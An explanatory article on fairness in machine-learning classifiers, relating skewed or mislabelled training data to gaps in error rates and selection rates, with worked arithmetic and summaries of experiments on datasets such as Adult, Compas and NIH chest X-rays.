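# Bias in Training Data, in Accuracy and in Decisions: When the Three Go Together in Classifiers and When They Do Not

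## Three kinds of bias and how each is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to pick out loan applicants likely to repay, hospitals to flag X-rays that may show disease, and employers to shortlist candidates. People call a classifier biased when it serves one group worse than another, but the word covers three different things: a skew in the examples it learned from, a difference between groups in how often it is wrong, and a difference between groups in what it decides. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the argument over what makes a test fair to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

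Most classifiers learn from past cases. Each case has inputs, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of an X-ray, and a label, which is the answer the classifier should learn to give, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as the method allows. For a new case, the model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and cases that score above it count as positive and the rest as negative. Lowering the threshold marks more people positive, some correctly and some incorrectly. Developers measure how well the classifier works by comparing its decisions with the labels on test cases that they kept out of training.

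### Data bias, performance bias and behaviour bias

Data bias is a skew in the training data that concerns a group, and it takes several forms. A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people on whom the classifier will be used. Label bias means that the recorded labels are systematically wrong for one group, as when doctors miss an illness more often in poorer patients and the records show those patients as healthy. Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records labeled by whether income is above $50,000, the base rate is about 31% for men and 11% for women. The data may also contain a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect, such as a hospital's mark on its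 X-rays.

Training data can also contain proxies, which are inputs that reveal a person's group without naming it. A first name on a résumé is a proxy for gender, so deleting the gender column does not hide gender from a classifier that is given first names. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the group from the remaining inputs and taking its AUC. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers in medical imaging call the same quantity group separability, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) counts anything below 0.9 as low.

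The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines data bias differently, and Ceccon and colleagues adopt its definition. It covers properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. A skew that produces no performance gap is therefore not a data bias. This makes the link between data bias and unequal performance true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test the link if data bias is defined by the data alone.

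Performance bias is a difference between groups in how often, or in which way, the classifier is wrong, measured against true labels. Behaviour bias is a difference between groups in what the classifier decides, measured without reference to true labels. Someone auditing a hiring tool can count how many women and men it shortlists without knowing who would have done the job well, and that is often all that anyone can count, since nobody observes how a rejected candidate would have performed. The usual measures are these:

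| Measure | How to compute it for one group | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | real positives ÷ everyone in the group | yes |
| Selection rate | people marked positive ÷ everyone in the group | no |
| True positive rate (TPR) | real positives marked positive ÷ all real positives | yes |
| False positive rate (FPR) | real negatives marked positive ÷ all real negatives | yes |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | yes |
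| AUC | chance that a random positive scores above a random negative | yes |

A gap is one group's figure minus the other's. The gap in true positive rates is called the equal opportunity gap. Equalized odds is stricter and requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. A classifier satisfies demographic parity if its selection rates are equal. These terms go back to the 2010s, and Zhao and Gordon (2019) set them out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, along with accuracy parity, which requires both groups to have the same overall error.

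The choice of measure can change which classifier appears more biased. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 1% and 2% on two groups, and another has 20% and 25%. The second is more biased if we measure the difference in error rates, which is 5 points against 1. The first is more biased if we measure the ratio, which is 2 against 1.25. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compares five real face recognition classifiers by the difference, the ratio, and a third measure based on sample sizes, and the rankings do not agree. The AUC can also hide a gap, because it depends only on how the scores rank people within a group. Two groups can have the same AUC while one group's scores are all slightly lower, and a single threshold will then miss more of that group's real positives.

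Measured gaps also depend on the test data. If the test labels carry the same errors as the training labels, a classifier that has learned to overlook illness in one group will look accurate on that group, so Ceccon and colleagues injected biases into the training data only and kept their test sets clean. The size and balance of the training set also affect the measured gaps. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of classifier on three benchmark datasets and found that, where the data held a large disparity, a small or unbalanced training set tended to make it look smaller. With such training sets, gaps in AUC and overall error were steadier than gaps in true or false positive rates.

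### Outcome disparity, error disparity and where they come from

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, made an early attempt to bring order to the field by distinguishing wrong answers from different answers. They surveyed work on language software and found that authors often meant different things by "bias". They proposed two kinds of disparity. An error disparity exists when a model's errors are larger for people with one value of an attribute, such as age or ethnicity, than for people with another. An outcome disparity exists when the model's predictions, broken down by the attribute, follow a different distribution from an "ideal" one. Error disparity corresponds closely to performance bias, while outcome disparity is related to behaviour bias but broader.

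Someone has to choose the ideal, which is easy for errors, where it is always the same error for everyone, but harder for outcomes. The true distribution in the population may be unknown. Where it is known, many people may not regard it as a goal. For example, most computer scientists are men, and a language model that writes "he" for computer scientists nine times in ten may match the facts while reinforcing a pattern that its users would like to change. People may also disagree on moral grounds. Shah and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers can agree on a direction, such as towards an even split of pronouns, without fixing an exact target. Measuring behaviour bias as a gap in selection rates treats equal rates as the ideal, which is also a choice and often a contested one.

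Shah and colleagues also treat bias as relative to a use, an idea they took from research on standardized testing. Under a 1981 definition from that field, a test is biased if it gives systematically different predictions for subgroups who are in fact identical on the thing predicted, and the same test may be biased in one application and unbiased in another. A model trained and used on the same population may show no disparity until someone applies it to a different one.

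They name four origins of bias. Their example of label bias, defined above, is hate speech detection, where annotators made more mistakes on posts by Black authors because they did not take into account how those authors speak. Selection bias arises when the people who produced the training data differ from the people on whom the model will be used. In 2015 researchers documented this in software that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The software had learned from the *Wall Street Journal* of the 1980s and 1990s, and it made more errors on text by people who were less like the newspaper's writers. Overamplification, now more often called bias amplification, means that a model's predictions are more skewed by group than its training labels were. Semantic bias occurs in embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meanings of words. For instance, the list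 for "doctor" may be closer to those for male pronouns than to those for female ones.

Only label bias and selection bias are properties of the task's training examples. Overamplification arises when the model is fitted, and semantic bias usually comes from components that someone else trained on other text. So a disparity in the output does not prove that the task's training data were at fault, and balancing those data does not guarantee that the disparity will go away. Balancing can even introduce a correlation that the model can exploit. Shah and colleagues describe a researcher who balances a dataset by age and thereby makes positive labels more common in one age group. Early models for distinguishing post-traumatic stress disorder from depression in social media posts mainly detected the writers' age and gender.

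### How error rates and base rates fix the selection rate

Performance and behaviour are tied together by arithmetic. The people a classifier marks positive are the real positives it catches plus the real negatives it flags by mistake. For any group, therefore:

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

This holds for every classifier and dataset. Accuracy has a similar formula, TPR × base rate + (1 − FPR) × (1 − base rate), because the correct decisions are the real positives marked positive and the real negatives marked negative.

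A classifier can have the same error rates in two groups and still select people from them at different rates. For example, one group of 1,000 people has 500 real positives, a base rate of 0.5, and another group of 1,000 has 200, a base rate of 0.2. The classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups. In the first group it marks 400 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives as positive, so it selects 450 people, a selection rate of 0.45. In the second it marks 160 of the 200 positives and 80 of the 800 negatives as positive, so it selects 240 people, a selection rate of 0.24, which is just over half the first group's rate.

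Matsui Smola and Smola give the general rule. When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the base rates differ, the gap in selection rates is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is as likely to select a real negative as a real positive.

Accuracy is 0.85 in the first group (400 + 450 correct decisions) and 0.88 in the second (160 + 720). It is higher in the second group because that group has more negatives, and the classifier labels 90% of negatives correctly but only 80% of positives in both groups. TPR and FPR therefore show no performance bias, while accuracy shows a small one in favour of the group that the classifier selects less often.

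Suppose a regulator or an employer requires a selection rate of 0.45 in both groups. One way to comply is to lower the threshold for the second group until its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.3375. The classifier then selects 180 of the 200 positives and 270 of the 800 negatives, or 450 of 1,000 people. Its mistakes in the second group rise from 120 to 290, and accuracy there falls from 0.88 to 0.71.

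| | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Second group, same error rates | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Second group, same selection rate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3375 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

A better classifier would lose less accuracy, but it would still lose some. If 450 of the second group's 1,000 people must be classified as positive and only 200 really are, at least 250 decisions must be wrong, so accuracy in that group cannot exceed 0.75. Zhao and Gordon proved more generally that when two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the example, the error rates are 0.15 and 0.29, which sum to 0.44, above the minimum of 0.3. This minimum applies to any method and falls to zero when the base rates are equal. It also assumes that the labels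 are correct. If the second group's base rate is 0.2 only because nobody recorded its other positives, some of the 250 decisions counted as errors may be correct.

Whether the original or the adjusted classifier shows an outcome disparity, as Shah and colleagues define it, depends on the ideal. If the ideal is equal selection rates, the original classifier misses it by 0.21 and the adjusted one meets it. If the ideal is each group's own base rate, the original classifier is off by 0.05 in one group and 0.04 in the other, while the adjusted one is off by 0.25 in the second group.

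Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split any gap in selection rates into three parts: one from the difference in true positive rates, one from the difference in false positive rates, and one from the difference in base rates. With the first group's base rate as the weight, the split reads:

selection gap = 0.5 × (TPR gap) + 0.5 × (FPR gap) + (base-rate gap) × (second group's TPR − FPR)

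For the adjusted classifier, the terms are −0.05, −0.119 and +0.169, which sum to zero. Selection rates are equal because two differences in error rates exactly offset the difference in base rates. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find no gap and would miss the differences in error rates.

Rivas and Frank also prove that equal selection rates are compatible with any gap in true positive rates, even when base rates are equal. For example, if two groups are each half positive, a classifier that gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other selects exactly half of each group, though its true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

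They saw a milder form of this in an experiment on the Adult data. They trained two models, a logistic regression (which scores people by a weighted sum of their inputs) and a small neural network, to withstand small deliberate changes to the inputs, and then added a penalty that narrowed the gap between men's and women's average scores. At a moderate penalty, the neural network's selection gap fell from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Its true positive gap went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 in women's, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. The logistic regression's balanced accuracy fell further, from 74.0% to 69.1%, and its true positive gap went from 17.3 points in men's favour to 3.0 in women's. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the true positive gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs,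 so the logistic regression's reversal could be chance, though the neural network's is harder to attribute to chance.

Compromises are possible, but they limit accuracy, and the limit can also be calculated. Suppose the two groups in the example must keep equal error rates while the selection gap shrinks from 0.21 to 0.1. TPR − FPR must then fall from 0.7 to 1/3. By a bound that Matsui Smola and Smola derive, the error rate across both groups must be at least 0.23, compared with 0.135 for the original classifier. When base rates differ, equal error rates also conflict with the requirement that positive decisions be correct equally often in both groups.

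### Where a gap in errors comes from

The identity does not explain the error rates it uses. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance to explain why a classifier errs more on one group. "Bias" here is a statistical term for a shortcoming of the model and has nothing to do with groups as such, so "model bias" is a safer name.

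Noise is the error that remains even with the best decision anyone could make from the available inputs. Consider applicants who look identical on paper and of whom 70% repay their loans. The best decision is to predict repayment, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Model bias and variance concern what happens when developers train the same kind of model on many different samples of data. Model bias is present when the majority of those models settle on something other than the best decision. Variance is how often a single trained model departs from the majority. If nine in ten models predict repayment, the majority is right to do so, model bias is zero and variance is 0.1. The total error is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, a little less than 0.3 + 0.1, because a model that departs from the best decision is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues put a weight on the noise term to account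 for this. The gap between two groups is then:

error gap = | (noise₀ − noise₁) + (model bias₀ − model bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |

Each term has a different remedy. More training data reduces variance, which tends to be larger for a group with few examples. Better inputs reduce noise. If a second pay slip or another blood test separates people who looked identical before, the best possible decision improves. Model bias depends on the kind of model. A straight-line rule may fit one group well and the other badly, and a more flexible model can reduce that bias. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can close the gap in expectation only by adding model bias or variance, which usually means doing worse on the group that was easier to predict.

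In practice, only variance is easy to estimate, by retraining on resampled data. The best possible decision is unknown for most real tasks, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that noise and model bias therefore often cannot be estimated directly in experiments. Chen and colleagues worked around this by training on increasingly large samples and fitting a learning curve of the form error = α·n^(−β) + δ to each group, where n is the sample size. They used the constant δ to estimate the error that more data would not remove.

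Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks and got three different results. On the Adult data, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, without giving it each person's sex. It missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, and it wrongly marked 11% of other men and 3% of other women as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, but the fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in people wrongly marked as high earners. Their estimates of noise were higher for men than for women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggested that the inputs may explain men's pay in those jobs better than women's.

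In predicting reviewers' ratings of books, by contrast, the model had a larger mean squared error for female authors (0.358) than for male authors (0.224), and the learning curves suggested that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could remove the gap. The third task was predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes on 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, yet the model's errors on the two groups were very different. Neither a group's share of the data nor its base rate was enough to predict how well the model would do on that group.

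Work since 2018 has kept the decomposition but qualified the advice to collect more data. Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separated the part of a gap inherent in the data distribution from the part caused by decisions in model development. They found that the best existing methods already remove the second part on standard tabular datasets of personal records, but that there is still much room for improvement when data has missing values. Extra data reduces variance, but it can also make a model reproduce a biased record more closely. Zhioua and colleagues found that collecting more examples from an underrepresented group typically widened the disparities they measured, since the new examples had the same skew as the old ones, and that balancing the outcomes in the data worked better.

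The selection-rate identity is exact, but it requires measured error rates. No such formula predicts those error rates from a skew in the training data, because the effect of the skew depends on the model, the inputs, the labels and the task. Only experiments and audits can show whether a group with fewer examples or worse labels has more errors, and whether a group with more errors receives different decisions.

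## Removing a group from the training data, and mislabelling it

Researchers can find out what a skew does by creating one on purpose. They train one classifier on the original data and another of the same kind on a copy damaged in a known way, then test both on the same untouched cases. Ceccon and colleagues did this in 2025 with the two faults people most often blame for unfair classifiers: too few examples of a group, and wrong labels for it.

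The EU AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems to look for both problems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, they must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, take measures against them, and use data that are "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends this last requirement to the labels. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

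### How the experiments worked

Ceccon and colleagues used seven public datasets. Five are tables of records: Adult, which contains census income data; Compas, which records whether US defendants reoffended within two years; Crime, which covers US communities and their violent crime rates; Folktables, a more recent US census survey, used here to predict who has a job; and German, which classes loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The other two are image datasets: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Fitzpatrick17k, which contains photographs of skin conditions and records each patient's skin type.

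In each dataset the team designated one group as historically disadvantaged. They used Adult twice, once for women and once for unmarried people, for eight tests in total. The positive label is always the one that helps the person, such as "good credit risk", "will not reoffend", or a finding of disease that leads to treatment. A low true positive rate therefore means people miss out on something they should have had.

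The team trained neural networks on the images, and logistic regressions, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tables. Support vector classifiers look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. No model received the group as an input or had a component meant to make it fair. The team damaged the training and validation data but not the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The test data could still contain errors from the original datasets. For instance, software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, so some of those labels were probably wrong.

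To create underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they kept every record but relabelled 20%, 80% or 100% of the group's positives as negative. The table shows the resulting equal opportunity gap, which is positive when the disadvantaged group does worse. The figures are averages over the ten runs, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

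| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Group's share of data | Group separability | Original gap | Group deleted | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 32% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 52% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas, African-American defendants | 40% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
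| Crime, communities not classed as Caucasian | 42% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, people not classed as Caucasian | 11% | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German, applicants aged 25 or under | 19% | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH, women | 46% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, people with very dark skin | 14% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

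### Deleting the group

Deleting most of a group hardly changed the gap. In the Adult dataset, deleting 80% of the women cut their share of the training data from 32% to about 9%, and the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.09. Deleting 80% of a group changed none of the eight gaps by more than 0.03.

Deleting the whole group clearly increased the gap in two cases. For women in Adult, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, because the model found 41% of high-earning women instead of 53% and the figure for men did not change. The random forest's true positive rate for women fell further, from 54% to 34%, and its gap reached 0.30. For women in the NIH X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Ceccon and colleagues point out that women make up nearly half of that dataset, so removing them also removes nearly half of the training examples. The NIH gap did not grow steadily as the team deleted more women. It was 0.04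 after they deleted 20% of the women and 0.03 after they deleted 80%.

In two tests, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data narrowed the gap. The largest changes were in random forests, where the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.16 for unmarried people in Adult and from 0.33 to 0.16 in Crime. In Adult, the forest found 35% of unmarried high earners when its training data included unmarried people and 51% when it did not. Base rates probably explain this. About 45% of married people in the data earn more than $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people gives higher scores in general and identifies more of the unmarried high earners.

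In the main tests, selection rates changed even less than true positive rates, except on Fitzpatrick17k, where the network has to tell tumours from other skin conditions. Trained on the original data, it marked light-skinned patients positive more often than very dark-skinned patients by 15 percentage points. Removing very dark-skinned patients from the training data reduced the difference to 9 points. However, balanced accuracy went from 1 point better for very dark-skinned patients to 3 points worse, which an auditor who counted only selections would miss, concluding that the classifier had become fairer. The gap in true positive rates went from 0.09 to 0.11, a change well within the variation between runs.

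The selection gap narrowed because false positives became more common among very dark-skinned patients relative to light-skinned patients. The network's false positive rate was roughly 11 points higher on light skin than on very dark skin with the original data, and roughly 5 points higher after the deletion. These differences follow from the published gaps in balanced accuracy and true positive rates.

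The three kinds of bias may not occur together even when the data is undamaged. In Crime, the logistic regression classed mostly white communities as low-crime at a rate 62 points higher than it did other communities, and it correctly identified low-crime communities at a rate 33 points higher when they were mostly white. Its balanced accuracy was still 2 points higher for the other communities, because it rarely classed the high-crime ones among them as low-crime. The model is therefore biased against the other communities by the first two measures but not by the third.

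### Mislabelling the group

Mislabelling a group did far more damage than removing it from the training data. When the team relabelled every woman with a positive finding in the NIH training data as healthy, the network's true positive rate for women fell from 44% to 3%, while the rate for men rose from 46% to 52%. The gap between them grew from almost zero to 0.48. In Adult the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.55. Mislabelling only 20% of high-earning women brought it to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman from the data. In Folktables the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09, even when every employed person in the disadvantaged group was mislabelled.

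When all the female high earners in its training data were mislabelled, the Adult model missed 95% of female high earners, but its balanced accuracy over the whole test set fell only from 77% to 73%. The drop was small because women make up only about 15% of the high earners in the data.

Selection rates were not much better as a warning. In the same test, the selection gap between men and women grew from 18 to 25 points, while the gap in true positive rates grew by 47 points. This follows from the identity that links selection rates to error rates. Only 11% of women in the data are high earners, so when the model misses 48 more of every 100 high-earning women, the women's selection rate falls by 0.48 × 0.11, or about 5 points. The rest of the change comes from false positives. In a group with a low base rate, a classifier can miss many of the real positives without much change in how many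 people it selects.

Compas shows the opposite danger, that a classifier can get much worse without any fairness measure getting worse. After complete mislabelling, the logistic regression's gap was 0.15, slightly smaller than the original 0.17. But it recognized only 7% of the African-American defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and only 22% of such white defendants, down from 85%. The support vector classifier predicted that every defendant would reoffend, so its gaps in true positive rate, selection rate and balanced accuracy were all zero. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than random guessing.

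A developer who has a small, badly labelled set of records from a disadvantaged group must decide whether to train on it. Ceccon and colleagues compared the gap when the group was absent with the gap when it was fully present and 20% of its positives were mislabelled. Leaving the group out gave the smaller gap in six of the eight tests, by 0.13 for unmarried people in Adult, 0.11 in Crime, 0.09 in German, 0.05 in Fitzpatrick17k, and 0.01 for women in Adult and in Folktables. Only the figure for unmarried people clearly exceeds the variation between runs, which was as large as 0.17 in Crime and German. Leaving the group out gave a slightly larger gap in Compas and NIH, by 0.02 and 0.03. Those two exceptions are doubtful, because mislabelling cannot affect the results for a group that is absent, and leaving the group out gave the smaller gap for both datasets in the separate experiments in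 the table above.

Whether partly mislabelled data on a group are better than none also depends on the kind of model. For women in the Adult dataset, including partly mislabelled data instead of leaving women out reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.20 with the random forest and from 0.25 to 0.18 with the support vector classifier. With logistic regression, the gap was 0.21 in both cases.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using these results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers who have a small amount of carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group give testing priority over training when they use it, and they repeat the advice in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the study. This makes sense because training often worked without the group, but nobody can measure a gap without group members in the test data. The test labels also have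 to be right, or the harm will not appear in the results, as happened with a US health-risk score that predicted patients' costs accurately but understated how ill Black patients were.

### Why it matters whether a classifier can recognize the group

The same relabelling severely degraded the X-ray classifier's performance for women but had little effect on the employment classifier's performance for people of colour. One explanation, which Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker had already proposed in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), is that group separability determines whether the effect of mislabelling one group is confined to that group.

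Their argument rests on a basic rule of probability:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x is the input, for example a scan, y is the label, and a is the group. The left side is the probability of a positive label given the scan, which a well-trained classifier estimates. It is a weighted average of the probabilities for each group, where each group's weight is the probability that a person with this scan belongs to it. If the group can be identified from the scan, one weight is close to 1 and the other close to 0, so the classifier in effect learns a separate rule for each group. If the scan contains no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the training data and are the same for everyone.

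Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the patients with a certain kind of scan are ill. Doctors have missed a quarter of the cases in group B and none in group A, so 45% of these patients are labelled ill in group B's training data, and 60% in group A's. If the classifier can tell the group from the scan, it learns a probability of illness of 0.45 for group B and 0.6 for group A. At a threshold of 0.5, it then declares every group B patient with such a scan healthy. If it can't tell the group and the groups are of equal size, it learns the average of the two, 0.525, for everyone. That is above the threshold, so both groups get the right decision despite the wrong labels.

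Averaging does not always rescue group B. If the true figure were 55%, the training labels would show 41% in group B, and the average would be 0.48. Both groups would then fall below the threshold. In general, if a fraction f of one group's positives is mislabelled and that group makes up a share s of the data, a classifier that cannot tell the groups apart learns the true probability multiplied by (1 − f·s). If it can tell them apart, it learns the true probability multiplied by (1 − f) for the mislabelled group and leaves the other group's unchanged. The lowest true probability that still leads to a positive decision at a threshold of 0.5 is then:

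| Mislabelled group | 25% of its positives mislabelled | All of its positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable, any size | 0.67, for that group only | none, for that group only |
| Not recognizable, 40% of the data (as in Compas) | 0.56, for everyone | 0.83, for everyone |
| Not recognizable, 11% of the data (as in Folktables) | 0.51, for everyone | 0.56, for everyone |

These figures are idealized, since they assume that the model fits the training labels perfectly, that people with the same inputs have the same true probability in both groups, and that the errors fall at random. Even so, they account for much of what Ceccon and colleagues observed. In the NIH data, where the network can tell women from men almost perfectly, complete mislabelling left women with almost no positive decisions and men with at least as many as before.

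Ceccon and colleagues attribute the mild results in Compas and Folktables to weak proxies, but the table suggests that the size of the mislabelled group matters too. The two datasets have almost the same group separability, 0.69 and 0.68, yet complete mislabelling lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate from 85% to 22% in Compas and only from 83% to 75% in Folktables. The mislabelled group makes up 40% of Compas and 11% of Folktables, and a small group's wrong labels have little effect on the average. Low separability spreads the damage over both groups, and the size of the mislabelled group determines how much damage there is. The gap between groups stays small in both datasets, so the gap alone does not show how much the mislabelling harmed the classifier.

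Jones and colleagues tested their account on five datasets of skin photographs, images of the back of the eye and chest X-rays, which they paired with sex, age, race or skin type to get eleven combinations. They first measured group separability, which ranged from 0.64 for sex in the eye images to 0.99 for sex in one X-ray dataset. They could predict every attribute they tried from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9. Then they mislabelled a random 25% of the positives in one group, such as women or people aged 60 and over. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on unaltered data.

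In the five combinations with separability below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed. In one X-ray dataset, MIMIC, accuracy for men also fell significantly when the women's labels were wrong. Jones and colleagues believe the network had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left fewer useful examples for learning the men's rule.

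Mislabelling may still harm groups with a separability below 0.9, even when the loss of accuracy is not significant. Skin type in Fitzpatrick17k had a separability of 0.89 in both studies, although the two teams drew the line between lighter and darker skin at different places. Jones and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled slightly fewer positives (20%) and found that the gap in true positive rates rose significantly, from 0.09 to 0.16. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. The true positive rate for very dark-skinned patients fell from 61% to 53%, but only 19% of those patients had a tumour, so accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, which is hard to detect in ten runs.

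Jones and colleagues also checked whether the networks had picked up group information. They froze each trained disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on mislabelled data encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, but networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind. This fits the formula, since group membership helps to predict the labels only if people who look alike have different labels depending on their group. It is weaker evidence that networks trained on ordinary medical data ignore group membership because, as the team acknowledges, real labels may already be wrong for one group.

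Ceccon and colleagues then varied how well the other inputs predict sex. In Adult, the 13 inputs besides sex predict it with an AUC of 0.93. They removed the input most strongly correlated with sex, retrained, and repeated this until five inputs were left and the AUC was 0.56. As the remaining inputs became weaker proxies for sex, each additional wrong label widened the gap less. In Folktables, where the AUC started at 0.68, removing inputs made little difference.

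Removing proxies is a good remedy only when the group information misleads the classifier. Jones and Glocker prove a version of this in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They call a method effective if it removes group information that an ordinary classifier would have used, and harmless if it removes nothing that helps to predict the label when the classifier is in use. No method can be both if the cases in use follow the same distribution as the training data, because an ordinary classifier uses group information that helps to predict the training labels, and that information then helps in use too. If one group's training labels are wrong and the classifier is judged against the correct ones, the two distributions differ, and removing the information can improve predictions. A developer therefore has to judge whether the labels are wrong before deciding whether to remove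 the proxies.

Clean test data are usually unavailable for making that decision, so Ceccon and colleagues looked for warning signs in the dataset itself. Their Data Bias Profile has three numbers. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and the second is group separability. The third is how much more reliably a classifier ranks the advantaged group's positives above negatives from either group than it ranks the disadvantaged group's positives above those negatives. When the team injected one kind of bias at a time, the matching number rose and the others stayed roughly flat in nearly all datasets, though in Compas the third number barely changed when they mislabelled people. They set no level at which a number should cause concern. They concede that it may be impossible to tell real differences between groups from wrong labels using numbers of this kind, so someone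 still has to find out how the labels were produced.

### When a shortage of examples does create a gap

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the research literature overemphasizes underrepresentation in training data. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove that a shortage of one group can by itself create an equal opportunity gap, even if every label is correct and the training set is very large. The two results are compatible because the proof depends on conditions that many datasets do not meet.

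The conditions follow from the formula above. A classifier that cannot fully recognize the group learns an average over groups, and a group's weight in that average falls with its share of the training data. This changes the result only if people with the same inputs but from different groups have different chances of being positive. Suppose that among people with a certain set of inputs, 70% of group B and 40% of group A are positive. If half of these people belong to group B, the classifier learns 0.55 and marks them all positive. If only a fifth belong to group B, it learns 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 and marks them all negative, including the 70% of group B who are real positives. If 55% of both groups were positive, the classifier would learn 0.55 whatever their shares.

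Ma and colleagues prove in general that adding more of group B to the training data raises the classifier's score exactly at those inputs where members of B are more likely to be positive than members of A with the same inputs. To derive a gap in true positive rates from this, they assume that the affected inputs lie just below the decision threshold and contain a larger share of B's positives than of A's. They also assume that balancing the groups does not leave A with the lower true positive rate. Under these conditions, the gap grows at least in proportion to the amount by which group A's share of the data exceeds one half.

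Ma and colleagues note that a low base rate in group B makes the condition less likely to hold, because members of B then tend to be less likely to be positive than members of A with the same inputs. In all eight of Ceccon and colleagues' tests, the disadvantaged group had the lower base rate. That may be one reason why deleting the group so seldom hurt it, and it is consistent with the result for unmarried people, who did better when the classifier was trained without them. We can also learn little from these tests about groups with a higher base rate than the majority, such as patients who have a disease more often and are rare in the data of the hospitals that develop the software.

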